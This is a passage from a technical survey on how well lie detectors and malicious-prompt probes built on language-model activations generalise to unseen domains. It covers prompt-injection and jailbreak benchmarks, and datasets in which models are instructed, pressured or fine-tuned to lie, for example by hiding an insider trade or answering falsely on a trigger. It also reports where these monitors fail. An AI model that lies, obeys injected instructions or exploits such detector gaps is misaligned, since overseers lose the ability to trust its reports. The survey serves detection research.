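where Var is the variance of the losses in the m training domains and β sets how much equality matters. The other version minimises the worst weighted sum of the losses, with weights that add up to 1 but can be negative. In the two-cue example, weights of 2 and −1 turn B's error rates of 20% and 10% into 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%, which is B's error rate in an imaginary domain where it is right only 70% of the time. A's error rate stays at 25%, so A wins. The weakness is that the method can't distinguish a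 domain that is hard from one that the classifier has learned badly. It can make a detector worse on easy lies just to match its performance on difficult ones, and Krueger and colleagues found that it did poorly when the amount of noise differed between domains.

Worst-group training minimises the loss of whichever group of examples currently has the highest loss. This doesn't help if the groups are the two training domains, because B's worst error rate is 20% and A's is 25%. On the coloured digits, Krueger and colleagues got only 22.3% accuracy from it in the reversed domain. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define the groups by combining the label with a suspected confound, so the researcher has to know the confound in advance. They pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of the 4,795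 training images showed a waterbird on land. With a strong penalty on the network's weights, worst-group training reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group, and ordinary training reached 21.3%. Without the penalty, worst-group training did no better than ordinary training on photographs of celebrities. Both scored 41.1% on the worst group, because a large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, and then no group has a high loss for the method to reduce. A probe with thousands of weights and a few thousand examples has the same problem.

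Domain-adversarial training aims at a different kind of invariance. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, add a second classifier that predicts which domain an example came from. During training, a "gradient reversal layer" multiplies that classifier's gradient by a negative constant before it reaches the feature extractor. The extractor therefore learns features that make the domains hard to tell apart. This equalises how often features occur in each domain, but not how they relate to the label. In the two-cue example, B indicates a lie half the time in both training domains, so it doesn't help the second classifier identify the domain, and training has no reason to remove it.

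| Method | What it compares | Cue A | Cue B | Cue chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Average error | 25% | 15% | B |
| Worst-group training, by domain | Highest error | 25% | 20% | B |
| Risk extrapolation, weights 2 and −1 | Extrapolated error | 25% | 30% | A |
| Domain-adversarial training | Average error, if domains look alike | 25% | 15% | B |

Matching features can also do harm when the proportion of positive examples differs between domains. Zhao, des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this difference sets a floor on the combined error in the two domains, whatever the matching method. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) adds that the better the match, the worse the combined error. Fomin's collections of prompts are an extreme case. Many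 are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so removing information about which collection a prompt came from also removes information about whether it is malicious. A classifier that can't tell a malicious collection from a benign one flags the same share of both. If it flags 30% of each, it misses 70% of the attacks and raises false alarms on 30% of the harmless prompts. The two error rates add up to 100% whatever share it flags.

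### More unstable features than domains

The two-cue example has one unstable feature and two training domains. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses the case of many unstable features. In its model, every example has some stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, and d unstable ones, whose averages for each label depend on the domain. The classifier receives only a mixture of these features. If the mixture is linear and there are more than d training domains, the invariance condition leaves only the stable features, barring coincidences. If there are d or fewer domains, and the unstable features' averages in those domains are linearly independent, some combination of unstable features also meets the condition. Adding that combination to the stable features gives a lower training loss than the stable features alone,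 so the method selects it. These results assume unlimited data in each domain.

Two unstable features can combine into a signal that looks stable across the training domains. Suppose that lies average (3, 1) on the two features in one training domain and (1, 3) in another, that honest answers average the negatives of the lie averages in every domain, and that the noise is the same throughout. Each feature's average changes between domains, but their sum averages 4 for lies and −4 for honest answers in both. In a new domain where lies average (−2, −2), the sum ranks lies below honest answers. A third training domain where lies average (4, 2) would have revealed that the sum is unstable, because it averages 6 for lies there, and no other combination of the two features would have looked stable across all three domains. Each extra domain rules out roughly one way of combining unstable features.

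The result for non-linear classifiers is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that matches the ideal stable classifier on almost all the training data, so its penalty is almost zero, but that behaves like an ordinary classifier in domains far enough from the training ones. If the relationship between the unstable features and the label reverses there, the classifier is wrong nearly every time. Preventing this requires training domains that cover roughly the whole range of possibilities, and with that coverage ordinary training would do about as well. This result is relevant to fine-tuned detectors like those of Hopkins and colleagues, but it doesn't apply to linear probes.

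### Problems with the penalty

The practical penalty can fail even when there are enough domains. Kamath and colleagues changed the two-cue example so that A is right 90% of the time, while B is right 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. In a new domain where B is right 10% of the time, the exact invariance condition gives a loss of 0.18, ordinary training gives 0.28, and the penalty at full strength gives 0.38. The penalty only checks whether rescaling all the scores together would reduce the loss, and a certain mixture of A and B passes that check. More training domains don't fix this if B is right more than 72% of the time in all of them. In this example, all three classifiers make the same yes-or-no decisions and differ only in confidence, but a monitor that flags only the top few scores depends on that confidence.

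Limited data creates another difficulty. If A is right 75% of the time, its accuracy measured on 500 examples has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so it could easily appear to be right 73% of the time in one domain and 77% in another. Kamath and colleagues simulated such errors by shifting the accuracies in three training domains by half a percentage point or less. When they then enforced the scaling condition exactly, the only predictor they found was the one that always outputs zero. A moderate λ tolerates small differences, but they knew of no principled way to choose it.

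Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that a low training loss by itself keeps the penalty small, whichever features produced that loss. A probe that separates its training data almost perfectly will therefore seem to satisfy the condition even if it relies entirely on the system prompt. Similar domains make this weakness worse. If cue B were right 86% and 84% of the time instead of 90% and 80%, λ would have to be 25 times as large before A beat B. Yoshida and Slavakis apply the idea behind risk extrapolation to the penalty, and their version outperformed other variants of invariant risk minimization on synthetic data and four image datasets. This may help when the training domains differ too little, but it can't reveal a confound that doesn't vary between them.

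### Results on images and text

In practice, ordinary training has been hard to beat. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets, leaving out one domain at a time. With a large network and standard image augmentation, ordinary training beat the best earlier results they list. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5%. Krueger and colleagues compared risk extrapolation with ordinary training and invariant risk minimization on four of the datasets, and the three methods' accuracies were within 1.4 points of one another on each. On one of the four, the coloured digits, all three averaged about 52% when the settings were chosen using only the training domains. Careful tuning has since improved ordinary training further, and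 *ERM++* (2023) reports that its version beat all the recent methods on the same benchmark.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for generalising to new domains is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. With the coloured digits, for example, models that use colour score higher on validation data from the training domains, so a researcher who picks the version with the highest validation accuracy ends up with a model that relies on colour, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

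Invariance methods may still be useful for lie detection despite these results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in all their datasets except the coloured digits, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not which label an image should get. For example, a cartoon of a dog and a photo of one are both labelled "dog", so there may be little for an invariance method to correct. Probe training data is often more like the coloured digits, because features such as system prompts and sentence style correlate with the label in one dataset but not in another.

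The experiment most like training a probe is in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, by Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026). They trained only a linear classifier, using 768-number representations of texts from DistilBERT, a small language model they left unchanged. The classifier judged whether a book review was helpful, which section a news article belonged to, or whether a film was a thriller or a romance. They planted shortcuts, such as a word that matched the label 70% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, and reversed the correlation in the test domain. Invariant risk minimization beat ordinary training by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points across all nine combinations of task and type of shortcut, but lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data.

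Two domains were enough here despite the 768 dimensions. This conflicts less with Rosenfeld and colleagues' result than it seems to, because a single planted shortcut acts much like a single unstable feature. In earlier work on textual inference that Grunenwald and colleagues review, the method gave little benefit when the domains were ordinary genres of writing, but it worked better when researchers built the domains to differ in how common a known bias was.

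### Five to twenty domains and a hundred dimensions

Applying this theory to deception probes takes some guesswork. A large model's activations have thousands of coordinates, though Ying and colleagues' estimate suggests that fewer than 100 dimensions matter. Studies of deception probes typically have between five and twenty training domains. Suppose that the activations mix their features linearly, that the features scatter as Rosenfeld and colleagues assume, and that 5 of 100 effective dimensions are stable and 95 are not. Under their theorem, combinations of unstable features that pass the invariance condition can span 95 + 1 − E dimensions, where E is the number of training domains. That is 91 dimensions with five domains and 76 with twenty, and guaranteeing that no such combination passes would take at least 96 domains.

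The real number could be lower, because it depends on how many independent ways the unstable features vary, which may be far fewer than 95. If deception datasets differ only in format, instruction wording and a few other respects, perhaps ten well-chosen domains would be enough, as long as new domains differ only in those respects too. On the other hand, some domains may be so similar that they add little variety. Natarajan and colleagues' probes for 16 types of deception fell into about four groups, so those types probably rule out fewer combinations than 16 unrelated domains would. The effective dimensionality could also be a misleading guide, since it measures how much the activations vary, and a direction with little variation can still predict the label.

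A probe can still succeed without a guarantee. Kumar's did with ordinary training, and the two-cue example suggests why this can work. If the training data also includes an equally large domain where B is right only 10% of the time, B's average accuracy falls to 60%, and a probe trained in the ordinary way follows A whenever the cues disagree. Kale and Vishwanath's retrained prompt-injection probes benefited from such counterexamples. For a known confound, collecting counterexamples therefore looks more useful than adopting a special training objective. These objectives are most useful when an unidentified confound varies noticeably between domains. Leave-one-domain-out tests could show whether they help on real deception data.

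### When domains disagree about deception

All of these methods assume there is something stable to find. Peters and colleagues assume that nothing intervenes on the outcome itself, and Arjovsky and colleagues accept that prediction becomes impossible if the way the label arises can change arbitrarily. In deception research, the label comes from the researchers' definition and often from their choice of prompt, so the label itself can change from one dataset to another.

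Suppose that a model has one clear feature for saying something false and another for trying to mislead, and that each is present in half of its responses, independently of the other. One dataset labels false statements as deceptive, and a second labels attempts to mislead as deceptive. Each feature then predicts the labels perfectly in one dataset and no better than chance in the other. The number of features present is an invariant predictor, because in both datasets a response with neither is never deceptive, one with both always is, and one with exactly one is deceptive half the time. But the count doesn't help classify fiction, which is false without misleading, or a misleading omission. It is also invariant only because the two features are equally common. If falsehoods outnumber attempts to mislead, a response with exactly one feature is probably deceptive by the first definition and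 probably honest by the second.

Disagreement can go as far as reversal. In Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted set, for example, the true statements count as lies. A predictor that worked on both that set and ordinary claims would have to track something other than falsehood, such as whether the response defies expectations. Such a predictor could exist only if the model represents that property the same way in both settings.

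Labelling errors can hide a shared signal even when every dataset defines lying the same way. If a quarter of the labels in one dataset are wrong at random (roughly the share that a second model disputed in Hopkins and colleagues' data), a feature that identifies lies perfectly will match only 75% of them, but it will match all the labels in a clean dataset. The strict invariance condition then rejects the feature because its relation to the recorded label varies. It would also reject a feature that always points towards lying but is more reliable in some domains than in others. Such a feature could still rank lies above honest answers in every domain, so the condition is stricter than an AUROC test. If an invariance method finds no common signal, the reason may be that the datasets define lying differently or were labelled with different amounts of care.

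## Leave-one-domain-out tests

The most direct way to find out whether a detector works in a new domain is to hide one from it during training. The survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) describes this as a common way of comparing training methods: train on some domains, then test on the rest without any adaptation. A leave-one-domain-out test hides each domain in turn:

1. Divide the examples into K domains, and merge any that really come from one source.
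2. Set one domain aside, including its innocent examples.
3. Using only the other K − 1 domains, choose the layer, the token position, the penalty on the weights and the threshold.
4. Train the detector on those K − 1 domains with those settings, then score the hidden domain once.
5. Repeat for every domain, and report each result as well as the average.

Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. If a researcher tries ten layers and reports the one that did best on the hidden domain, they have used that domain's labels to build the detector. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection and don't accept it as a valid benchmark. They ask anyone who uses it to say so and limit the number of tries.

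One legitimate way to choose a detector's settings is to hold back a random part of each training domain and pick the settings that do best on those parts. This takes less computing, but it assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones. Another is to leave out each training domain in turn and pick the settings with the best average on the left-out domains. That suits a detector meant for unfamiliar domains, but it takes more computing. With 17 domains there are 136 ways to leave out two, so comparing seven combinations of layer and token position takes 952 training runs, plus 17 final ones. This is practical for logistic regression. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) uses a compromise, reserving one domain purely for choosing settings.

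*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) estimates how much information about the test domain leaks through oracle selection by comparing the accuracy of oracle and ordinary selection. The leak shrinks when researchers hold out several domains at once, because one setting can rarely be tuned to suit them all.

Test data can also leak in through earlier work. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* uses layer 15 because that layer had the highest cross-domain AUROC in an analysis by Ying and colleagues. Their domains included insider trading, which is also one of the paper's test sets, so the test data may have influenced the choice of layer. The effect is probably small, but confirming this would require choosing the layer again without insider trading.

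The threshold matters as much as the layer. Someone watching for a new kind of lie has no labelled examples of it to set a threshold with, and the error that Cooney and colleagues corrected shows how much better a badly set threshold can make a detector look.

### What ordinary cross-validation rewards

Ordinary cross-validation splits the examples at random, usually into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the others. Examples from every dataset then appear in both the training and test data. A classifier that recognises which dataset an example came from can use what it has learned about that dataset. If the dataset is entirely harmful or entirely harmless, the classifier can label every example correctly just by recognising the dataset.

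In Fomin's benchmark, eleven collections contain only malicious or only benign prompts, and two of the mixed ones are more than 90% malicious. A detector could identify only which collection a prompt came from and use that collection's share of malicious prompts as its score. Going by the published sizes and shares, it would label about 90% of the prompts correctly and have an AUROC of about 0.97.

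When a collection is left out of training, this detector can only guess. A real classifier may do worse than guessing, because it will treat the unfamiliar collection like the training collection it most resembles. For instance, if all the emails in the training data were ordinary office correspondence, an email carrying an attack would look harmless to it.

### Eighteen collections of prompts

Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, ran the leave-one-out test on detectors of malicious prompts, using roughly 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. The 47% that are malicious include harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), injected instructions and attempts to extract a secret password. Two collections use the same system prompt about a password, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 held-out tests.

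The main detector was a logistic regression on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on official test sets from the same sources, but 0.912 when each collection was held out of training. For Gemma-3-27B and two small Qwen models, the reported gaps between cross-validated and held-out AUROC were between 8.0 and 16.5 points, although cross-validated AUROC was always above 0.99. The published AUROCs for the smallest Qwen model, 0.998 and 0.829, actually imply a gap of 16.9 points. A partial run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 8B model, with a held-out AUROC of 0.910.

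Six collections come with their own test sets, so we can compare accuracy on each with and without that collection in the training data. The two columns use different samples from each collection.

| Collection | Share malicious | Accuracy, source seen in training | Accuracy, source hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
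| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (office emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (overridden instructions) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Half the prompts in the Jayavibhav collection are malicious, so a classifier can't infer a prompt's label by recognising the collection, yet Jayavibhav has the largest gap. The probe must have learned ways of telling attacks from harmless prompts that work only in that collection. Collections with only malicious or only harmless prompts make the problem worse but don't cause all of it.

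The results varied widely between collections and between models. InjecAgent hides an attacker's instructions in the output of a software tool. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks without having trained on any of them, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the probe caught 28.7% at one layer and 64.8% at the last. Detection rates also differed between two collections of plainly worded harmful requests, at 90.8% for AdvBench and 42.8% for HarmBench. An average over collections therefore poorly predicts the result for any one of them.

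Some of the lost AUROC may come from the way Fomin pooled the scores. AUROC needs both classes, and most of the held-out collections contain only one, so Fomin computed a single AUROC over all the held-out scores. Those scores come from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe's scores run higher than another's, the pooled AUROC can fall even when each probe ranks its own collection perfectly. Accuracy has a related weakness, because it depends on a threshold of 0.5, while the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some collections to 0.73 for another. The collections with both classes allow a cleaner check, because AUROC can be computed separately for each. Those AUROCs ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the probes did rank some collections poorly.

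Fomin also broke the rule about settings when comparing the four models, choosing each one's layer and token position by held-out accuracy. This probably inflates the held-out results, so the true gaps would be somewhat larger. The choice of layer can greatly change accuracy on individual collections. On BIPIA, a collection of emails, code and tables with planted instructions, the Llama probe's held-out accuracy was 63.1% at the last layer and 7.4% at layer 19. For the main Llama result, Fomin used the last layer as a default, even though another layer did slightly better.

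The main finding, that the detectors generalise badly, seems fairly safe from commercial bias, because a security vendor has little interest in showing this about its own detectors. The comparison with existing guardrails calls for more caution, since a vendor does have an interest in how its detectors compare with rival products. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the held-out probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections and Meta's LlamaGuard caught 27.4%, while LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of harmful requests and the probe 63.9%. Fomin set the probe's threshold for this comparison using the held-out benign collections, which someone applying the probe to new data could not do.

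### Weights that depend on one dataset

To find out which features fail to carry over, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, with an average of 47 active per token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept, so people can look up what activates it.

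Fomin then trained a probe on these features and measured coefficient retention, which is how much of a feature's weight survives when a dataset leaves the training data:

r = minimum over i of w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w

Here w is the feature's weight in the probe trained on all the datasets, and w₍₋ᵢ₎ is its weight when dataset i is left out. For example, an invented feature might have a weight of 2.0 on a benchmark of three datasets. Its weight is 1.9 without dataset A, 2.2 without B and 0.3 without C. The ratios are 0.95, 1.10 and 0.15, and retention is the lowest of these, 0.15. Nearly all of the feature's apparent value came from C, which the average ratio of 0.73 would not have shown. A negative retention means that the weight changes sign when some dataset is left out.

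Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. They made up 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is arbitrary, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the Llama count from 7 to 28. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so checking that ratio alone would not have flagged them.

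Low retention is a useful warning, but retention doesn't establish whether a feature is genuine. A feature that responds to instructions hidden in tool output could have low retention just because only one dataset contains such attacks. A feature that responds to a formatting quirk shared by two datasets could have high retention, because the quirk remains in the data when either one is removed.

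When Fomin deleted all 14 shortcuts, the mean AUROC over the mixed collections fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The small drop would be expected if many features each encode a little about the source of a prompt, and it suggests that pruning suspicious features one by one is a poor way to repair a detector.

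### Removing what identifies the dataset

As a second line of evidence, Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 collections a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% of the time using the raw final-layer activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. High accuracy is unsurprising, since collections such as office emails and password riddles differ in many ways. The result shows that information about a prompt's collection is available to a probe, but not that the probe uses it.

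Fomin then used the weights of a 17-way dataset classifier to find the 16 directions that best distinguished the collections, removed them from the activations, and repeated the leave-one-out test. Held-out accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas it should have risen if these directions carried only dataset quirks. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by an average of 0.02 points over ten trials. The malicious-prompt probe also had 9.2% of its weight in the 16 dataset directions, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance.

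Fomin concludes that the directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those that identify attacks. Some overlap is inevitable because so many of the datasets contain only one class. Random directions are also an easy comparison to beat, and removing 16 directions along which activations vary a lot would have been a harder test. The average obscures large gains and losses, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on the email attacks in LLMail and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

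This removal was one of seven remedies that Fomin tried. None came close to closing the gap.

| Remedy | Change in held-out accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | +0.4, unstable between runs |
| Removing the 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
| Weighting examples by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by 1 / square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
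| Balancing malicious and benign examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Deleting shortcut features (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

Fomin did not try invariant risk minimization or risk extrapolation, so this does not show that invariance methods fail on activations. Those two may well fail too, especially with so many single-class datasets. A dataset with only malicious prompts has no relation between a feature and the label to compare with the relation in other datasets.

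### More datasets

The obvious response to a gap like this is to collect more datasets. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), who all work for Zenity, used the same protocol on 29 datasets with 168,440 prompts in total. Their paper is mainly about how typing errors disturb probes, but before adding any errors they measured how well five probe designs did on held-out datasets.

The ordinary linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.998 in cross-validation to an average of 0.814 over the seven hidden datasets that contain both classes. The best design, which learns how much attention to give each token, averaged 0.918. The linear probe's fall was much larger when false alarms were limited to 1%. It caught 97.4% of malicious prompts in cross-validation and 38.9% in the hidden datasets, even though David and colleagues reset the threshold on each hidden dataset to keep the false-alarm rate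 at 1%. Adding a short fixed text after each prompt and taking the activations at the end of that text raised the share caught in the hidden datasets to 47.2%.

Overall accuracy was measured at a fixed threshold of 0.5, on the grounds that tuning it for each dataset would test the tuning as well as the probe. The five probe designs were between 77.5% and 82.1% accurate. Accuracy depended far more on which dataset was held out than on which design was used. On one dataset of harmless multi-turn conversations with software tools, every design was less than 3% accurate because it raised a false alarm on almost every conversation.

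They also found evidence that pooling scores can mislead. One non-linear design averaged an AUROC of 0.844 within the hidden datasets but only 0.747 when they pooled the scores, because the scale of its scores shifted from one training run to the next.

It isn't clear that the extra datasets helped. Among six collections that appear in both studies, the linear probe's held-out accuracy rose on three and fell on three. The largest change was a drop from 63.1% to 40.4% on BIPIA. The two studies trained their probes differently, so the comparison is rough.

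An earlier study found more encouraging results from training on varied tasks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for a single linear boundary between right and wrong answers in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on eight datasets from three other kinds: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. They were unusually careful about settings, using only performance on the training tasks to choose which parts of the model to use and how many dimensions of each.

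A logistic-regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82.3% accurate on that set and 54.4% accurate on the eight others, where guessing gives 50%. Training on the 41 datasets raised accuracy on those eight to 69.2%. A difference-of-means probe reached 70.5%, and 77.1% on a different model, Mistral-7B. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

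Liu and colleagues take this as support for a universal boundary. The probes did only modestly better than asking the main model whether each answer was right, which gave 64.8%. Adding the test datasets to the training data improved the logistic-regression probe by about ten points, to 79.1%, and the difference-of-means probe by about one, to 71.6%. Most of what the difference-of-means probe had learned was therefore common to all the tasks, but it wasn't enough to classify any of them very well. Logistic regression's extra accuracy on familiar datasets came largely from features that didn't carry over to new ones.

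These labels mark wrong answers, many of which the researchers generated or picked at random, so the result concerns factual errors, not lies. It also partly conflicts with Azizian and colleagues' later finding that training on six datasets helped little on a seventh. The larger number of datasets here, forty-one rather than six, may explain the difference.

### Lies of a kind the detector has never seen

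There are very few leave-one-domain-out results for deception itself. The closest recent one is from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), which examines what outside auditors need in order to check a model. One of its tasks is lie detection in four open-weight models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, using transcripts from Liars' Bench.

They trained small neural-network probes on one kind of lie, in which a system prompt tells the model to deceive and the model gives a wrong verdict on a statement it can otherwise judge correctly. They tested the probes on three others. In the first, the model falsely denies knowing something to a user who has announced a harmful purpose. In the second, it gives such a user a different multiple-choice answer from its usual one. In the third, called the convincing game, it describes itself as the opposite of what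 it usually says it is.

With the most data and the most access to the models' layers, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie and 0.67 on the others. On the changed multiple-choice answers it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance. Llama's best result was on the convincing game, where AUROC fell by only 0.18. Goyal and colleagues point out that the system prompts in that game can also include an instruction to lie, which suggests that the probes partly detect the instruction. Label noise may partly explain the near-chance results, since Cooney and colleagues found it in the Harm Pressure setting.

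More training data often made transfer worse. With more transcripts, AUROC on the familiar lies kept rising, but on new lies it held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined slightly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that extra data fits the probe more closely to one kind of lie. This is plausible, though a probe with 25 times as many parameters did a little better on new lies, and it should have done worse if overfitting were the only cause. Rising accuracy on a familiar test set therefore doesn't show whether a lie detector is getting better at detecting other lies.

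Training on a single kind of lie is a harsher test than a leave-one-out rotation, which would train on all the kinds but one. Hopkins and colleagues came closer to a rotation by training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half. Most of the improvement on the types used in training came within the first 400 examples, and it did not carry over to the other half. Kumar held out writing styles, not kinds of lie, and Ying and colleagues trained their pooled probe without holding out any domain. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) examines fabrications, omissions and exaggerations one at a time and leaves combinations of them to later work.

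Hardly anyone seems to have run the full leave-one-domain-out rotation with activation probes across several kinds of deception. It would take few resources, since Natarajan and colleagues already have ten deception datasets. Training on nine at a time and testing on the tenth would show how much of the success of their dataset-specific probes depends on having seen the dataset.

### What a passed test leaves open

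A detector can pass every leave-one-domain-out test without using any general signal. Suppose six domains form three pairs, and lies differ from honest answers only in coordinate 1 in the first pair, coordinate 2 in the second, and coordinate 3 in the third. A probe trained on all six has the direction (1, 1, 1). If one domain is held out, the probe can still learn the right coordinate from the other domain in its pair, so AUROC is 1 in all six tests. In a seventh domain, where lies differ only in coordinate 4, AUROC is 0.5. Holding out both domains in a pair would have exposed the problem.

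AdvBench and HarmBench showed a similar effect in Fomin's benchmark. The probe caught 71.1% of their requests on average when Fomin held out one dataset and trained on the other, but 44.6% when Fomin held out both. Detection of jailbreaks and indirect injections hardly changed in the same test, so researchers have to check case by case whether training on one dataset improves detection on another. About a tenth of the prompts, all benign, had exact copies in another dataset, so some of the "unseen" benign prompts had been in the training data.

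Deception datasets are especially likely to share a method of producing lies, because most researchers get models to lie by telling them to or by giving them a role. For example, Nyoma's held-out subjects all used the same fiction-game prompt. If every dataset in a rotation relies on explicit instructions, a probe that detects only the instruction will pass. A better design would group the datasets by how researchers produced the lies and hold out a whole group at a time.

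Even when the domains are well separated, their number limits how much a passing result can prove. If a detector passes in all 17 hidden domains, and these are a random sample of the domains it will meet in use, then at 95% confidence it could still fail in as many as 16% of the domains it meets. With seven hidden domains, the figure is 35%. The sample is never random, since it contains only domains for which somebody could collect and label examples. Attackers can also look for wording that a detector misses, and Fomin notes that this is a separate problem, which held-out datasets don't measure.

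## From instructed lies to lies a model chooses

In most of the datasets described so far, the prompt instructed the model to lie. If we treat the cause of a lie as its domain, then training a probe on instructed lies and testing it on lies the model tells without being instructed to is a leave-one-domain-out test. The result matters more for monitoring a model than whether a probe trained on geography also works on history.

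Researchers have no collection of lies that models clearly chose to tell, so they use substitutes. They give the model an incentive to lie without telling it to, put it under pressure, or fine-tune it to lie. These may not be equivalent, because some of the resulting lies may be reflexes and not the calculated deception that Smith and colleagues want to detect. To tell the two apart, an observer has to change the circumstances. For example, a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may only have learned that whining opens doors. One test is whether it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it. A detector could be perfect on calculated deception and still miss reflexes, so failure on a substitute doesn't necessarily predict failure on calculated deception.

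### Seven datasets of lies

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) brings together several of these substitutes. *The Geometry of Lies* describes it as a benchmark of 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open-weight models wrote.

| Dataset | What leads the model to lie |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | A system prompt that tells it to deceive |
| Convincing game | A game in which it describes itself as the opposite of what it usually says it is |
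| Insider trading | An insider trade to conceal |
| Harm pressure, choice | A multiple-choice question from a user with a harmful purpose |
| Harm pressure, knowledge report | A hazardous question that it is asked whether it can answer |
| Gender-Secret | Fine-tuning to deny knowing the user's gender |
| Soft-Trigger | Fine-tuning to answer falsely when a trigger appears |

Under the benchmark's definition, a model believes whatever it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. In the harm-pressure choice set, for instance, the model answers a question correctly in several harmless phrasings and then wrongly in a harmful one. Gender-Secret has no such neutral setting, because the model denies its belief about the user's gender whenever anyone asks. Researchers have to infer that belief from other answers, such as advice that presupposes the user's gender.

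The benchmark's main probe is trained on instruction pairs. For a second probe, each response is followed by the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and a prefilled answer of "No", and the probe uses the model's activations at that answer. The third detector is a language model judge that reads the transcript. On most datasets, the instruction-pair probes had a balanced accuracy near chance. The judge did best overall, but none of the three detectors could detect false denials of knowledge.

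Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, so it depends on the threshold. Liars' Bench sets the threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. A probe that passes 99% of honest responses and catches 5% of lies has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, however well it ranks the rest. Probes with near-chance results may therefore still rank lies above honest responses often enough to be useful. But better thresholds would not be enough to catch most lies. When *The Geometry of Lies* set a separate threshold for each dataset, flagging 1% of that dataset's honest answers, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

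Training on several kinds of lie looks more promising. On Llama-3.3-70B, *The Geometry of Lies* trained a probe on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out. Excluding the denials of knowledge, scores averaged about 0.92, similar to the best persona direction. This is close to the rotation of held-out datasets that deception research mostly lacks. However, it covers few datasets, and prompts in the convincing game can contain an instruction to lie, as those in the instructed set do.

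### Text the model did not write

Instruction pairs also differ from chosen lies in that the monitored model usually did not write the statements. *The Geometry of Lies* cites Kirch and colleagues (2026) as showing that probes perform worse when trained on such text. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from that of changing the dataset.

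Hollinsworth and colleagues used DolusChat, a dataset where the system prompt contains a sensitive fact and the response either discloses or conceals it. People or leading commercial models wrote the original responses, and the researchers had Llama models write their own versions. A detector trained on the original text did badly on the models' own text. When its threshold was set to catch nearly all the lies, it also flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful responses. For the 70-billion-parameter model, training on its own text and testing on the original was almost as harmful as the reverse, while training and testing on its own text kept false alarms low. The problem therefore seems to be the mismatch between training and test text, which would mean that training on other authors' text is harmful only if the detector later has to judge the model's own.

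Changing the dataset had a similar effect. Detectors trained and tested on DolusChat raised false alarms on under 3% of truthful responses when set to catch 90% of lies, except in the smallest models. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detectors on MASK instead, the false-alarm rate rose above 30% for Qwen models but was lower for Llama models.

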